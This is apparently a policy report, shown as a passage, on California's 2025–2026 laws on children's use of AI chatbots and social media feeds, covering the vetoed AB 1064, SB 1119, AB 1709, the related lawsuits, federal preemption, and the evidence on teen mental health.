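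The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, led the opposition. It argued that a general-purpose chatbot could comply only by excluding minors, because almost any such system might foreseeably produce a forbidden reply. For instance, weight-loss tips that help most users could encourage an eating disorder that a girl has not mentioned. The accuracy rule also seemed to leave chatbots little room for tact when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. In its veto request, CCIA (2025) welcomed amendments that narrowed the bill but still called its definitions vague. TechNet ran social media ads against the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025).

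In his veto message, Newsom made the same central argument, that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He added that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to judge what it produces. His reading of the bill was plausible. The word "foreseeably" would have given operators some protection, but lawsuits and news reports had already publicized many of the failures the bill listed, so an operator would have struggled to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

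Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the legislation's defeat on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Common Sense Media was on the losing side, and its description is hard to check against official filings. Companies and trade groups that lobby in California report their total payments each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but generally don't divide the money between bills.

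### The rival ballot measures

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which reused much of AB 1064 and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely reflected existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail.

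On 9 January 2026 the two organizations replaced their measures with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote it, said it would require age assurance, give parents control over children's use of AI, and prohibit simulated romance and advertising targeted at children. It would also have required independent safety audits and parental consent to sell a child's data, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

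CalMatters described the measure as an amendment to the state constitution, while Ballotpedia described it as a change to ordinary state law. Either would have been hard for lawmakers to revise later. California's legislature needs voter approval to amend the constitution, and it also needs voter approval to change a law that voters passed, unless the measure itself allows the change.

Other child safety groups were wary of a measure that OpenAI had helped to negotiate. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California told lawmakers that it would shield companies from accountability, LAist reported. Children Now complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the campaign.

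The agreement still shaped the law. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, as attempts to build on the ballot measure's framework. Like the measure, SB 1119 includes age assurance, audits, parental controls and advertising limits. The agreement also made it awkward for OpenAI to oppose duties it had offered to put before voters, though industry groups continued to fight some of them.

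### What changed between AB 1064 and SB 1119

| Point | AB 1064, as vetoed | SB 1119, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No chatbot for children if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct |
| Flattery | No putting agreement ahead of accuracy or safety | No praise or flattery disproportionate to the context |
| Relationships | No erotic or sexually explicit exchanges | No obscene or sexual abuse material, simulated romance or claims to be human or conscious |
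| Mental health | Therapy only under a professional's direct supervision | No attempt to diagnose or treat, except by regulated medical chatbots |
| Which chatbots | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal dialogue | Those that can meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship |
| Learning a user's age | Actual knowledge until 2027, then a reasonable determination | An age signal or fallback method, or children's protections for everyone |

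The most important change, shown in the first row, is that SB 1119 sets a standard for the care an operator takes, rather than for what its chatbot can do, as AB 1064 did. An operator that tests and filters its chatbot well can therefore keep serving teenagers even if the chatbot sometimes fails. This answers Newsom's objection, but families have more to prove.

Compared with AB 1064, SB 1119 adds default time limits, parental controls, a crisis protocol, risk assessments and audits. It also drops the test of factual accuracy, which critics had said would make companies and regulators decide what is true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

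### OpenAI's support for SB 1119

OpenAI was on neither the support nor the opposition list for SB 1119's committee hearing on 1 July. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, endorsed the bill. Lawmakers amended the bill the same day and narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report summarized in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*. Politico also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two did not speak directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

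OpenAI had a clear interest in a change to how SB 1119 treats children's past chats. The June version would have put these chats in an "ephemeral mode" by default, requiring the operator to permanently delete each conversation within 48 hours. The signed law instead restricts the use of earlier conversations, with looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. In its letter, OpenAI praises lawmakers for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of memory", which the company says helps its chatbot recognize worrying patterns and support long-term study.

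The company had also launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with parental controls, break reminders and a ban on romantic engagement. It already had some of the features SB 1119 requires, which a smaller rival might have to build. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that annual risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. The signed law partly addresses this by dropping the annual assessments and giving smaller operators more time before their first audit.

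OpenAI distinguished SB 1119 from laws on addictive feeds because, in its view, "AI is not social media." It supported the law, but not every detail. O'Leary (2026) wrote in a public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, that further study during implementation could help improve key provisions.

### The final votes

The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) gives the votes on the two Senate bills, and LegiScan's *CA AB2* (2026) gives the vote on AB 2.

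| Bill | House giving final approval | Vote | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | Senate | 39–0 | 31 August |
| SB 867 | Senate | 39–0 | 31 August |
| AB 1709 | Assembly | 78–0 | 31 August |
| AB 2 | Assembly | 73–0 | 28 August |
| AB 1856 | Assembly | 69–0 | 27 August |

On 31 August, the Senate voted 39–0 to pass AB 1709, the social media bill that the industry opposed. The Assembly passed SB 1119, the chatbot bill that OpenAI supported, by 64–4 the same day.

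A bill can pass unanimously even if some legislators are reluctant, because they can withhold support without voting no. LegiScan lists six Assembly members as absent for AB 2. But support did cross party lines, and one of AB 2's five listed legislative sponsors, Joe Patterson, is a Republican.

These majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but that put little pressure on Newsom because California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. The political setting had changed more. Meta had just settled with the states, and Gizmodo noted that the public was souring on AI and that Newsom was expected to run for president in 2028. Newsom cited parents' exhaustion and inaction in Washington.

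### Who took which side

Legislative committees list each group's position. A group that wants changes can register as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The table uses the lists for the hearings on 30 June and 1 July, except where it gives a later date.

| Organization | SB 1119 (chatbots) | AB 1709 (addictive features) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Support | Support; co-sponsor by August |
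| CITED | Support | Support |
| Children's Advocacy Institute | Support if amended | Support |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Not listed | Support |
| OpenAI | Support from 28 August | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Oppose |
| Trevor Project | Not listed | Oppose |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Oppose |
| EFF | Not listed | Oppose |
| CCIA and TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |

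Wiener describes Common Sense Media as the sponsor of SB 1119, but the Assembly committee's analysis lists the bill's author as the sponsor and the group only as a supporter.

**Chatbots.** In Senator Steve Padilla's announcement, Adam Raine's parents called SB 1119 a "serious and much needed step forward." CITED argued that chatbots learn to agree with users, even a teenager who says she feels worthless, because agreement earns good feedback. It also favored the strict default settings, saying parents can't keep up with every new control.

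Some supporters wanted the legislation to go further. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute asked lawmakers to borrow from a New York bill that builds on AB 1064. The signed law doesn't go that far and still allows a chatbot to act as a friend.

TechNet replied that California had barely begun to apply SB 243, so it was too early to know whether that law was working. It also pointed out that legislators had removed mandatory audits from SB 243 a year earlier. The state's certified public accountants objected that their profession already covered this kind of audit, and they asked to be exempt from the new rules for auditors.

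**Addictive features.** Pediatricians supported AB 1709 because of research linking heavy social media use to stress and depression. Common Sense Media argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable to features built to hold their attention because their self-control is still developing. The state's police chiefs also supported the bill.

The Trevor Project objected to an account ban but agreed that social media can harm young people and welcomed the proposed advisory commission. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branch warned that young people would move to less regulated services. Several youth groups also opposed the bill, including Gen-Z for Change and Design It For Us, a coalition that grew out of the campaign for California's 2022 design code.

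The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded these objections when AB 1709 was still a ban on accounts. Lowenthal later amended the bill in ways that partly addressed them. EPIC praised the amendments, but EFF did not.

Common Sense Media also sponsored AB 2, the bill on damages. The Office of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal (2025) said the bill targeted companies that knew from their own research that their products caused harm. EFF, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed both AB 2 and AB 1709, mainly out of concern for lawful speech.

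Several groups took different positions on different measures. Oakland Privacy wanted SB 1119 to protect users of every age but opposed AB 1709. CITED opposed the joint ballot measure, then supported SB 1119, which borrowed from that measure. EFF opposed AB 1709 to the end but dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after amendments.

Meta, Google and Apple do not appear by name on the committee lists for SB 1119 or AB 1709. All three belong to the trade group CCIA, whose position may not match that of every member. After the signing, Meta told ABC News that a "tailored experience" is part of what makes Facebook and Instagram valuable to teenagers.

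### Surveys of teenagers

Both sides claimed to speak for young people, but the surveys that supporters cited covered teenagers' experiences, not their views on the bills. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by Wiener, nearly a third of teenagers said that talking with an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking with friends. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about one in five teenagers said social media harmed their mental health. Teenagers who gave these answers could still oppose a two-hour limit on chatbots or the loss of a personalized feed.

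## Court challenges and possible federal override

On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to stop California from enforcing AB 1709 against them. The law's ban on personalized feeds and autoplay for under-16s takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the case depends on whether a feed ranked by a user's own behavior counts as speech. The Ninth Circuit is already considering that question in a case about SB 976, the 2024 law on children's feeds.

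### The three suits against AB 1709

The companies filed separate complaints against Attorney General Rob Bonta. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) lists them:

| Plaintiffs | Federal court and case number | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Northern District of California, 5:26-cv-13204 | Parents should be able to choose |
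| Meta | Northern District of California, 3:26-cv-13201 | Arranging a feed is an editorial decision |
| TikTok and its US joint venture | Central District of California, 2:26-cv-12965 | TikTok would have to redesign its service for younger users |

All three companies argue in their complaints that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 bars it, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Each asks the court to declare the challenged provisions unlawful as applied to its own services and to forbid Bonta to enforce them against those services, so the law will still bind other platforms even if all three win.

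Google claims that Section 230 bars the law's limits on both personalized feeds and autoplay, but its First Amendment claim covers only the feed limits. If a court accepted only the First Amendment claim, YouTube would still have to turn off autoplay for users under 16.

As of 6 November, The Dispute Index listed no hearing or ruling in the three cases. Filing a complaint does not suspend a law, so the ban will take effect on schedule unless a court grants a preliminary injunction.

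TikTok's choice of the Central District could matter. The three companies that challenged SB 976 in 2025 all sued in the Northern District, where Judge Edward Davila ruled against them. A Central District judge does not have to follow Davila's reasoning, although California could ask to move the case to the Northern District. Ninth Circuit rulings bind both courts.

EPIC, the privacy group that supported AB 1709, filed a brief on California's side in the SB 976 cases. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes the new suits as mostly repeating arguments Davila had rejected. That description is fair for the claim that feeds are speech. But Davila's ruling did not cover Section 230 or a ban on autoplay, and SB 976 lets parents consent to a personalized feed.

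### The fight over SB 976

NetChoice, the trade association that also challenged California's design code, sued over SB 976 in 2024 on behalf of its members. Judge Davila blocked the rules on notifications and on publishing the number of minor users, but not the limits on feeds. The Ninth Circuit then put the whole law on hold until it had decided NetChoice's appeal.

In September 2025, the appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* left the feed limits in place and blocked only one more rule, on like counts. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not argue the point for all its members at once. NetChoice also had not shown that most of the law's effects were unconstitutional.

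The three companies responded with their own suits in November 2025. They called SB 976 a content-based restriction on speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025), while Bonta's office said the law was "about protecting speech." The second round has gone as follows:

- **5 August 2026:** Davila refused to block the feed limits.
- **12 August:** MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the limits would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable".
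- **21 August:** Davila refused to suspend the limits during the appeal. He found no proof that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).
- **September:** The companies asked the Ninth Circuit for the same relief, and California opposed it. The companies pressed their request on 10 September, the day Newsom signed AB 1709.
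- **October:** California filed a brief asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold the limits, as Davis, in *California To Court*, reported.

The appeal could largely decide the First Amendment claim against AB 1709, because both laws define an addictive feed in almost the same words.

According to Davila's order, SB 976 requires services to give parents a way to limit a minor's time on an addictive feed. The default limit is one hour a day, and a verified parent can change it. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) imprecisely describes this as a one-hour daily cap on a minor's default feed.

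### Is a ranked feed speech?

The companies rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court compared platforms that moderate posts to the newspaper in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which Florida could not force to print a politician's reply to criticism. But the Court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond "solely to how users act online".

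Nelson described a range of feeds. At one end, an algorithm carries out human editors' instructions or promotes the platform's own message, and the First Amendment probably protects it. At the other end, the algorithm gives users what they appear to want, which "probably is not expressive". Each company therefore had to explain how its own feed worked.

*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) divides the process of choosing what users see into two stages. First, the company removes or demotes material that breaks its rules, such as hate speech. Then an algorithm ranks what remains for each user. Meta's models, for example, estimate the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combine the estimates into one score.

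Davila accepted that the first stage expresses a company's values. He held that the second does not, because the company makes no judgment about what a post means. The company's supposed message is that the user will find a post interesting, but data about the user determines which posts are chosen. In his view, the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. A platform shows cat videos, for example, because the user has watched similar ones, not because its managers think cats are good.

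The companies replied that people design these systems and decide what they should aim for. Davila answered that a choice that conveys no message does not become expression just because people are involved in it. He also rejected a comparison with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on using data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs to them. In that case, the drug companies already had a message and used the data to deliver it.

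The companies also argued that the limits violate teenagers' right to receive information. Davila disagreed because SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and still lets minors search for any post. TikTok and YouTube objected that search is a poor substitute when there are so many videos, since a teenager can't search for a musician she has never heard of.

Meta has a good argument on appeal. *Moody* left open the question of feeds that respond *solely* to users' behavior, and Facebook's feed also applies content standards. Davila avoided this problem by treating the content standards and the response to behavior as separate stages, but higher courts may not accept that separation. *Moody* treated Facebook's main feed as expressive even though it was personalized, and a magazine is protected even if it prints whatever its readers want.

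Davila relied in places on Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, which a majority of the Court did not join. The phrase "dumb pipes", which Davila applied to the companies' feeds, comes from that opinion.

California's best reply is that its laws don't restrict platforms' expressive choices. Platforms can still remove hateful posts, demote misleading ones for everyone and put their editors' favorites at the top, but they may not use a child's viewing history to decide what the child sees. The laws in *Moody*, by contrast, would have forced platforms to carry posts they disliked.

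Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result. If the Ninth Circuit upholds his reasoning, the First Amendment claim against AB 1709's feed limits will probably fail too.

### How strictly would a court review the law?

Davila did not decide which level of scrutiny applies, because he found no protected expression. If a higher court disagrees, the next question is whether the law depends on the content of speech. If so, strict scrutiny applies and AB 1709 would probably fail. Otherwise, intermediate scrutiny applies and the state has a reasonable chance of winning.

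The Ninth Circuit has already rejected two arguments that SB 976 as a whole is content-based. NetChoice pointed to the law's exemption for services limited to commercial transactions or consumer reviews. Nelson called this a close question but compared the exemption to rules on soliciting business, which courts treat as content-neutral. NetChoice also objected to the law's focus on social media, but Nelson replied that it covers any service with a personalized feed. AB 1709 has the same exemption and also covers websites and apps in general, so his reasoning on both points should apply to it.

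The court treated two other rules in SB 976 differently:

- **Like counts.** A platform could show a minor a post but not tell her how many people had liked it. The court held that this rule targeted a particular message, so strict scrutiny applied. The rule failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.
- **Private accounts.** By default, only people connected to a minor can see her posts. The court held that this rule was content-neutral. It passed intermediate scrutiny because it could reduce screen time and compulsive use.

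A limit on ranking resembles the rule on private accounts more than the one on like counts, because it applies whatever the posts are about. A November 2025 ruling on a Florida law also helps California. A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, let Florida bar children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with addictive features. The majority thought the law was content-neutral and likely to survive intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit may consider that reasoning but does not have to follow it.

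The companies may also argue that AB 1709 is too vague. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim against SB 976, including the complaints that "addictive feed" has no clear standard and that its many exceptions are confusing. The same reasoning should apply to AB 1709.

### What the loss of parental consent could change

The two laws differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| Point | SB 976 | AB 1709 | Whom the difference helps |
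|---|---|---|---|
| Ages covered | Under 18 | Under 16 | California |
| Parent's consent | Lifts the limit on feeds | Makes no difference | The companies |
| Autoplay | Can cost a feed its exception | Banned | Unclear |
| Accounts | May continue | Must lose addictive features or close | The companies, if the court sees the law as a ban |

Nelson noted that families can opt out of SB 976 if they don't share California's views about internet addiction. Families cannot opt out of AB 1709.

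Under Davila's reasoning, this difference should not affect the First Amendment claim. If ranking posts isn't expression, the state can restrict it with or without a parent's permission. Consent matters if the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court decides that these feeds are speech.

The companies could then point to SB 976 as a less restrictive way to protect the same children. That argument would be very damaging to the state's case under strict scrutiny, and even under intermediate scrutiny the state must take other options seriously. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics partly because Massachusetts had not shown that it had seriously tried less intrusive measures. California has had little time to learn whether parental consent works, because the Ninth Circuit kept SB 976 on hold for most of 2025.

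The state can answer that parental consent is a weak safeguard, because a parent may agree without understanding the risk or give in to a teenager's pestering. It can also point out that AB 1709 leaves a child many ways to see the same posts. But the state would need evidence that consent fails often enough to justify taking the choice away from every family.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) adds to the difficulty. California argued that its ban on selling violent video games to minors supported parents, but the Supreme Court replied that the law supported only what the state thought parents ought to want. Even that law let parents buy the games for their children.

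Google's emphasis on parental choice fits this argument, but Google may not be able to assert parents' rights. In the SB 976 case, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of internet users when it challenged age checks on its members' behalf. Parents could bring their own suit, and Google can still argue that the lack of consent shows the law restricts Google's own speech too much.

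The option to close accounts raises another risk. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it cut them off from a major source of news and debate. AB 1709 still contains a finding on a minimum age from its original version, which the companies could quote to argue that the legislature expected young users to be excluded.

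### Age checks and the Texas ruling

AB 1709 also burdens adults, who must pass an age check before they receive a personalized feed. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to rule on SB 976's age checks because they did not begin until 2027 and the Attorney General had not written the rules. The first reason will no longer apply when the checks begin on 1 January 2027.

California can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic sites. AB 1709 is milder in one respect, because adults who refuse its age check can still search and see posts from accounts they follow, while the Texas law blocks them from the whole site. Most checks under AB 1709 will also rely on a device's age signal, not an identity document.

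However, the Texas ruling in *Paxton* concerned material that is obscene for minors, and little of what appears in a teenager's feed fits that description. The companies can argue that *Paxton*'s reasoning doesn't apply if ranking a feed is speech. If ranking isn't speech, an adult who refuses the age check loses only a convenience, and California's defense depends much less on *Paxton*.

### The Section 230 claim

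A company can win a Section 230 challenge even if the First Amendment does not protect its feed. Under the Ninth Circuit's three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Section 230 bars a claim that treats (1) an online service (2) as the publisher or speaker (3) of information someone else provided.

Platforms easily meet the first part, and most feeds meet the third because users make or share the posts. The dispute will be about the second. The companies can argue that choosing and ordering other people's posts is publishing, so a law that punishes a particular way of ordering them treats the platform as a publisher. The same argument covers autoplay, since a platform that starts the next video is presenting someone else's content.

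Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has already accepted part of this argument in the federal social media cases. In 2023, she held that Section 230 barred injury claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. She later dismissed parts of the states' claims that Meta's practices were unfair, as the state AGs' *States Answer Brief* (2025) acknowledges. Her rulings do not bind the judges in the AB 1709 cases, but the companies will cite them.

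California can answer that AB 1709 regulates what a platform does with a child's data, not what it publishes. The law doesn't require a platform to review, remove or change any post. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's ban on processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals. The rental sites could comply without monitoring or removing any listing, so the ban did not treat them as publishers. AB 1709 is a harder case because it concerns the display of posts, while Santa Monica's rule concerned payments.

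The state may also argue that the companies contradict themselves by calling the feed their own speech when they invoke the First Amendment and other people's information when they invoke Section 230. A federal appeals court found this argument persuasive in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), but the Ninth Circuit has not adopted that court's reasoning. The companies can reply that a newspaper's letters page reflects the editor's choices even though readers wrote the letters.

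California has won a narrower point about Section 230. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in the states' case. The court said Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The California Attorney General's Office presents the ruling as a victory in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). The ruling let the trial go ahead, but it doesn't establish that Section 230 permits a limit on feeds.

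The outcome of this claim is harder to predict than that of the companies' other claim, because neither round of the SB 976 litigation tested it. It is also the only one of the two that could remove the autoplay ban for YouTube.

### NetChoice's suit over warning labels

NetChoice has also sued over AB 56, the 2025 law that requires mental health warnings on social media. NetChoice argues that the state may not force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. AB 56 is not one of the 13 laws, but it takes effect on the same day as most of them.

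From 1 January 2027, a platform must show the warning each day when a minor first opens it. The warning cites the US Surgeon General and says that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms" and has not been proven safe for young users. This first warning lasts ten seconds unless the user dismisses it. After three hours of use in a day, and then every hour, an unskippable warning must fill at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds.

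The First Amendment generally protects a company from having to repeat the government's message. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) allows an exception for commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. California can argue that the warning accurately reports the Surgeon General's view and describes an association rather than a cause. NetChoice can reply that researchers dispute the harm and that a true statement can still mislead.

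The warning's size may be its biggest weakness. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to cover 20% of soft drink advertisements, because the city had not shown that a smaller one would fail. A federal appeals court also blocked the health warnings that the Texas law in *Paxton* required on pornographic sites, though it upheld the law's age checks. The Supreme Court did not review the ruling on the warnings. In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado blocked that state's social media warnings.

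A loss on AB 56 would have little effect on AB 1709, because forcing a company to display a statement raises a different legal question from limiting how it ranks posts.

### How the other laws could reach court

A company usually challenges a law by suing the official who enforces it. Companies can challenge AB 1709, SB 1119, AB 1946 and AB 2246 this way because public prosecutors can enforce all four.

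AB 2 is much harder to block in advance because it works only through families' lawsuits. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court largely refused to let abortion clinics sue in advance to block a Texas law that private plaintiffs enforced. A social media company will probably have to wait until a child sues, then argue that the higher damages are unconstitutional or that Section 230 bars the claim.

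A challenge to SB 1119 would rest mainly on the First Amendment, because Section 230 gives chatbot operators little help. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that they are. If a higher court holds that they are speech, the rules on flattery, romance and claims to be conscious would be the most vulnerable, because they depend on what the chatbot says. The time limits apply regardless of subject and would be easier to defend. Most of the duties begin in July 2027, so operators have less reason to sue now than social media companies do.

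AB 1946's 48-hour deadline for blocking reported sexual images of minors may conflict with Section 230 more directly than AB 1709 does, because it makes a platform liable for leaving up something a user posted. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let two boys sue over a slow report to the national clearinghouse and a hard-to-use reporting system, but it did not allow their other claims. By that reasoning, the duty to provide a working reporting form is less vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge than the duty to block images. Platforms may still hesitate to sue, because few would want to defend a right to leave up child abuse images.

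**AB 2246** replaces the 2022 design code that NetChoice is challenging in court, so NetChoice would have to direct its objections at the new text.

### Could federal law override the package?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. But it has not enacted a general ban on state AI laws, and no federal law specifically overrides SB 1119.

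In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI and automated decision systems. Senators then discussed a shorter moratorium that exempted state laws on children's online safety, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought that condition would defeat the exemption. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

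President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws. He also told officials to identify burdensome ones, consider withholding some broadband funds from the states that have them, and draft a proposal for Congress.

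The order's exception for child safety covers only the proposal to Congress, so the wording doesn't stop the task force from suing over SB 1119 or SB 867. A suit would still need a legal basis, because a president can't cancel a state law by order. One theory is that state AI laws burden trade between states. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens that theory, since the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though out-of-state producers bore most of the cost. It would also be politically awkward to sue over a law named after a teenager who died.

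In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress. They would override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children. That is narrower than the exception in the order, which covered child safety laws without that condition. The effect on California's package would vary:

- SB 1119 and SB 867 would be the most exposed, because they apply specifically to AI chatbots.
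- AB 2 would be fairly safe as an AI matter, since it builds on the general negligence rule and doesn't mention AI.
- SB 1276 and AB 1946 would probably survive, because the recommendations give bans on child sexual abuse material as an example of what states may keep.
- AB 1709 is not written as an AI law, but a broad definition of AI or "automated decision systems" could include software that ranks posts.

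Federal bills on children's safety could be a greater threat to California's laws than those on AI. In December 2025, a House subcommittee approved 18 such bills. Its version of the Kids Online Safety Act would stop states from enforcing any law that "relates to" the act's provisions. That could include AB 1709 and parts of AB 2246, even where California's rules are stricter. The Senate's version would let states give children more protection. The House package also included the SAFE Bots Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not talking to a human and advise them to take breaks. It would displace state laws on the same subjects, including parts of SB 1119.

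Existing federal privacy law is a smaller obstacle. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act overrides state rules that are "inconsistent" with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the act does not override state laws that forbid the same conduct. AB 2246 goes further than the federal act in places, so a company could argue that the state law's extra duties are inconsistent. That argument would be much weaker for 13- to 17-year-olds, whom the federal act doesn't cover.

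## Evidence on whether limits on social media help teenagers

The case for AB 1709 depends on the claims that personalized feeds and autoplay harm teenagers and that removing them helps. Long-term studies link heavy or compulsive social media use to a higher risk of depression and suicidal behavior, but few measured feeds or autoplay separately, and experiments on those features have mostly involved adults. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s is the closest real-world test, but it had changed children's habits so little after three months that it can't yet show whether less social media improves their mental health.

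### Long-term studies of harm

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) followed 4,285 American children for four years from about age 10. It measured addictive use by asking, for example, whether children had tried to use social media less and failed. Children whose addictive use of social media rose over time were 2.14 times as likely to report suicidal behavior as those whose addictive use stayed low, and children with the highest levels were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at the start of the study made no difference to this likelihood.

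These results support the general approach of AB 1709, which also targets compulsive use rather than screen time, but they don't show that feeds are the cause. Highly addictive use of video games was also linked to a higher risk, and most games have no personalized feed. The researchers measured suicidal behavior in the same year that they last measured addictive use, so some children may have turned to their phones because they were already in distress.

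*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) dealt better with that problem. It used yearly surveys of nearly 12,000 American children, starting at age 9 or 10, and compared each child's own answers over time. When children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later. A rise in symptoms did not predict more social media use.

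*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) examines depression, anxiety, poor well-being and self-harm between the ages of 12 and 18. It uses data from about 1,200 Melbourne children whom researchers have followed every year since 2012, when the children were eight or nine. EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals* reports that more frequent use slightly raised the risk of later problems in both sexes, and that the effect was strongest in girls aged 12 and 13. The girls were that age around 2016, before TikTok arrived in Australia, so today's feeds could have a different effect.

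The studies that California legislators relied on mostly compared heavy users with lighter ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these, among others, in its April analysis of AB 1709:

| Young people studied | Daily use | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6,595 US adolescents | More than 3 hours | Double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety |
| 10,904 British 14-year-olds | 3 to 5 hours | Depressive symptoms up 26% in girls and 21% in boys |
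| Same group | More than 5 hours | Depressive symptoms up 50% in girls and 35% in boys |
| 221,096 adolescents in two countries | More than 5 hours | 64% more likely to report low well-being than those using it less than 1 hour |
| More than 2,300 British students | More than 3 hours at age 11 or 12 | More likely to have depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 |

The first row overstates its source. In 2019, Riehm and colleagues found that teenagers who used social media had double the risk of having emotional and behavioral problems together. Their risk of emotional problems alone, such as depression and anxiety, was 60% to 78% higher than among teenagers who didn't use social media.

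### Why these studies leave the cause open

Loneliness, bullying or poor sleep may lead a teenager to use social media more, and family trouble can cause both heavy use and depression. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Following children over time helps by showing which change came first, but a third factor may still explain both. For example, falling out with her friends in March might lead a girl to scroll more in April and become depressed in June.

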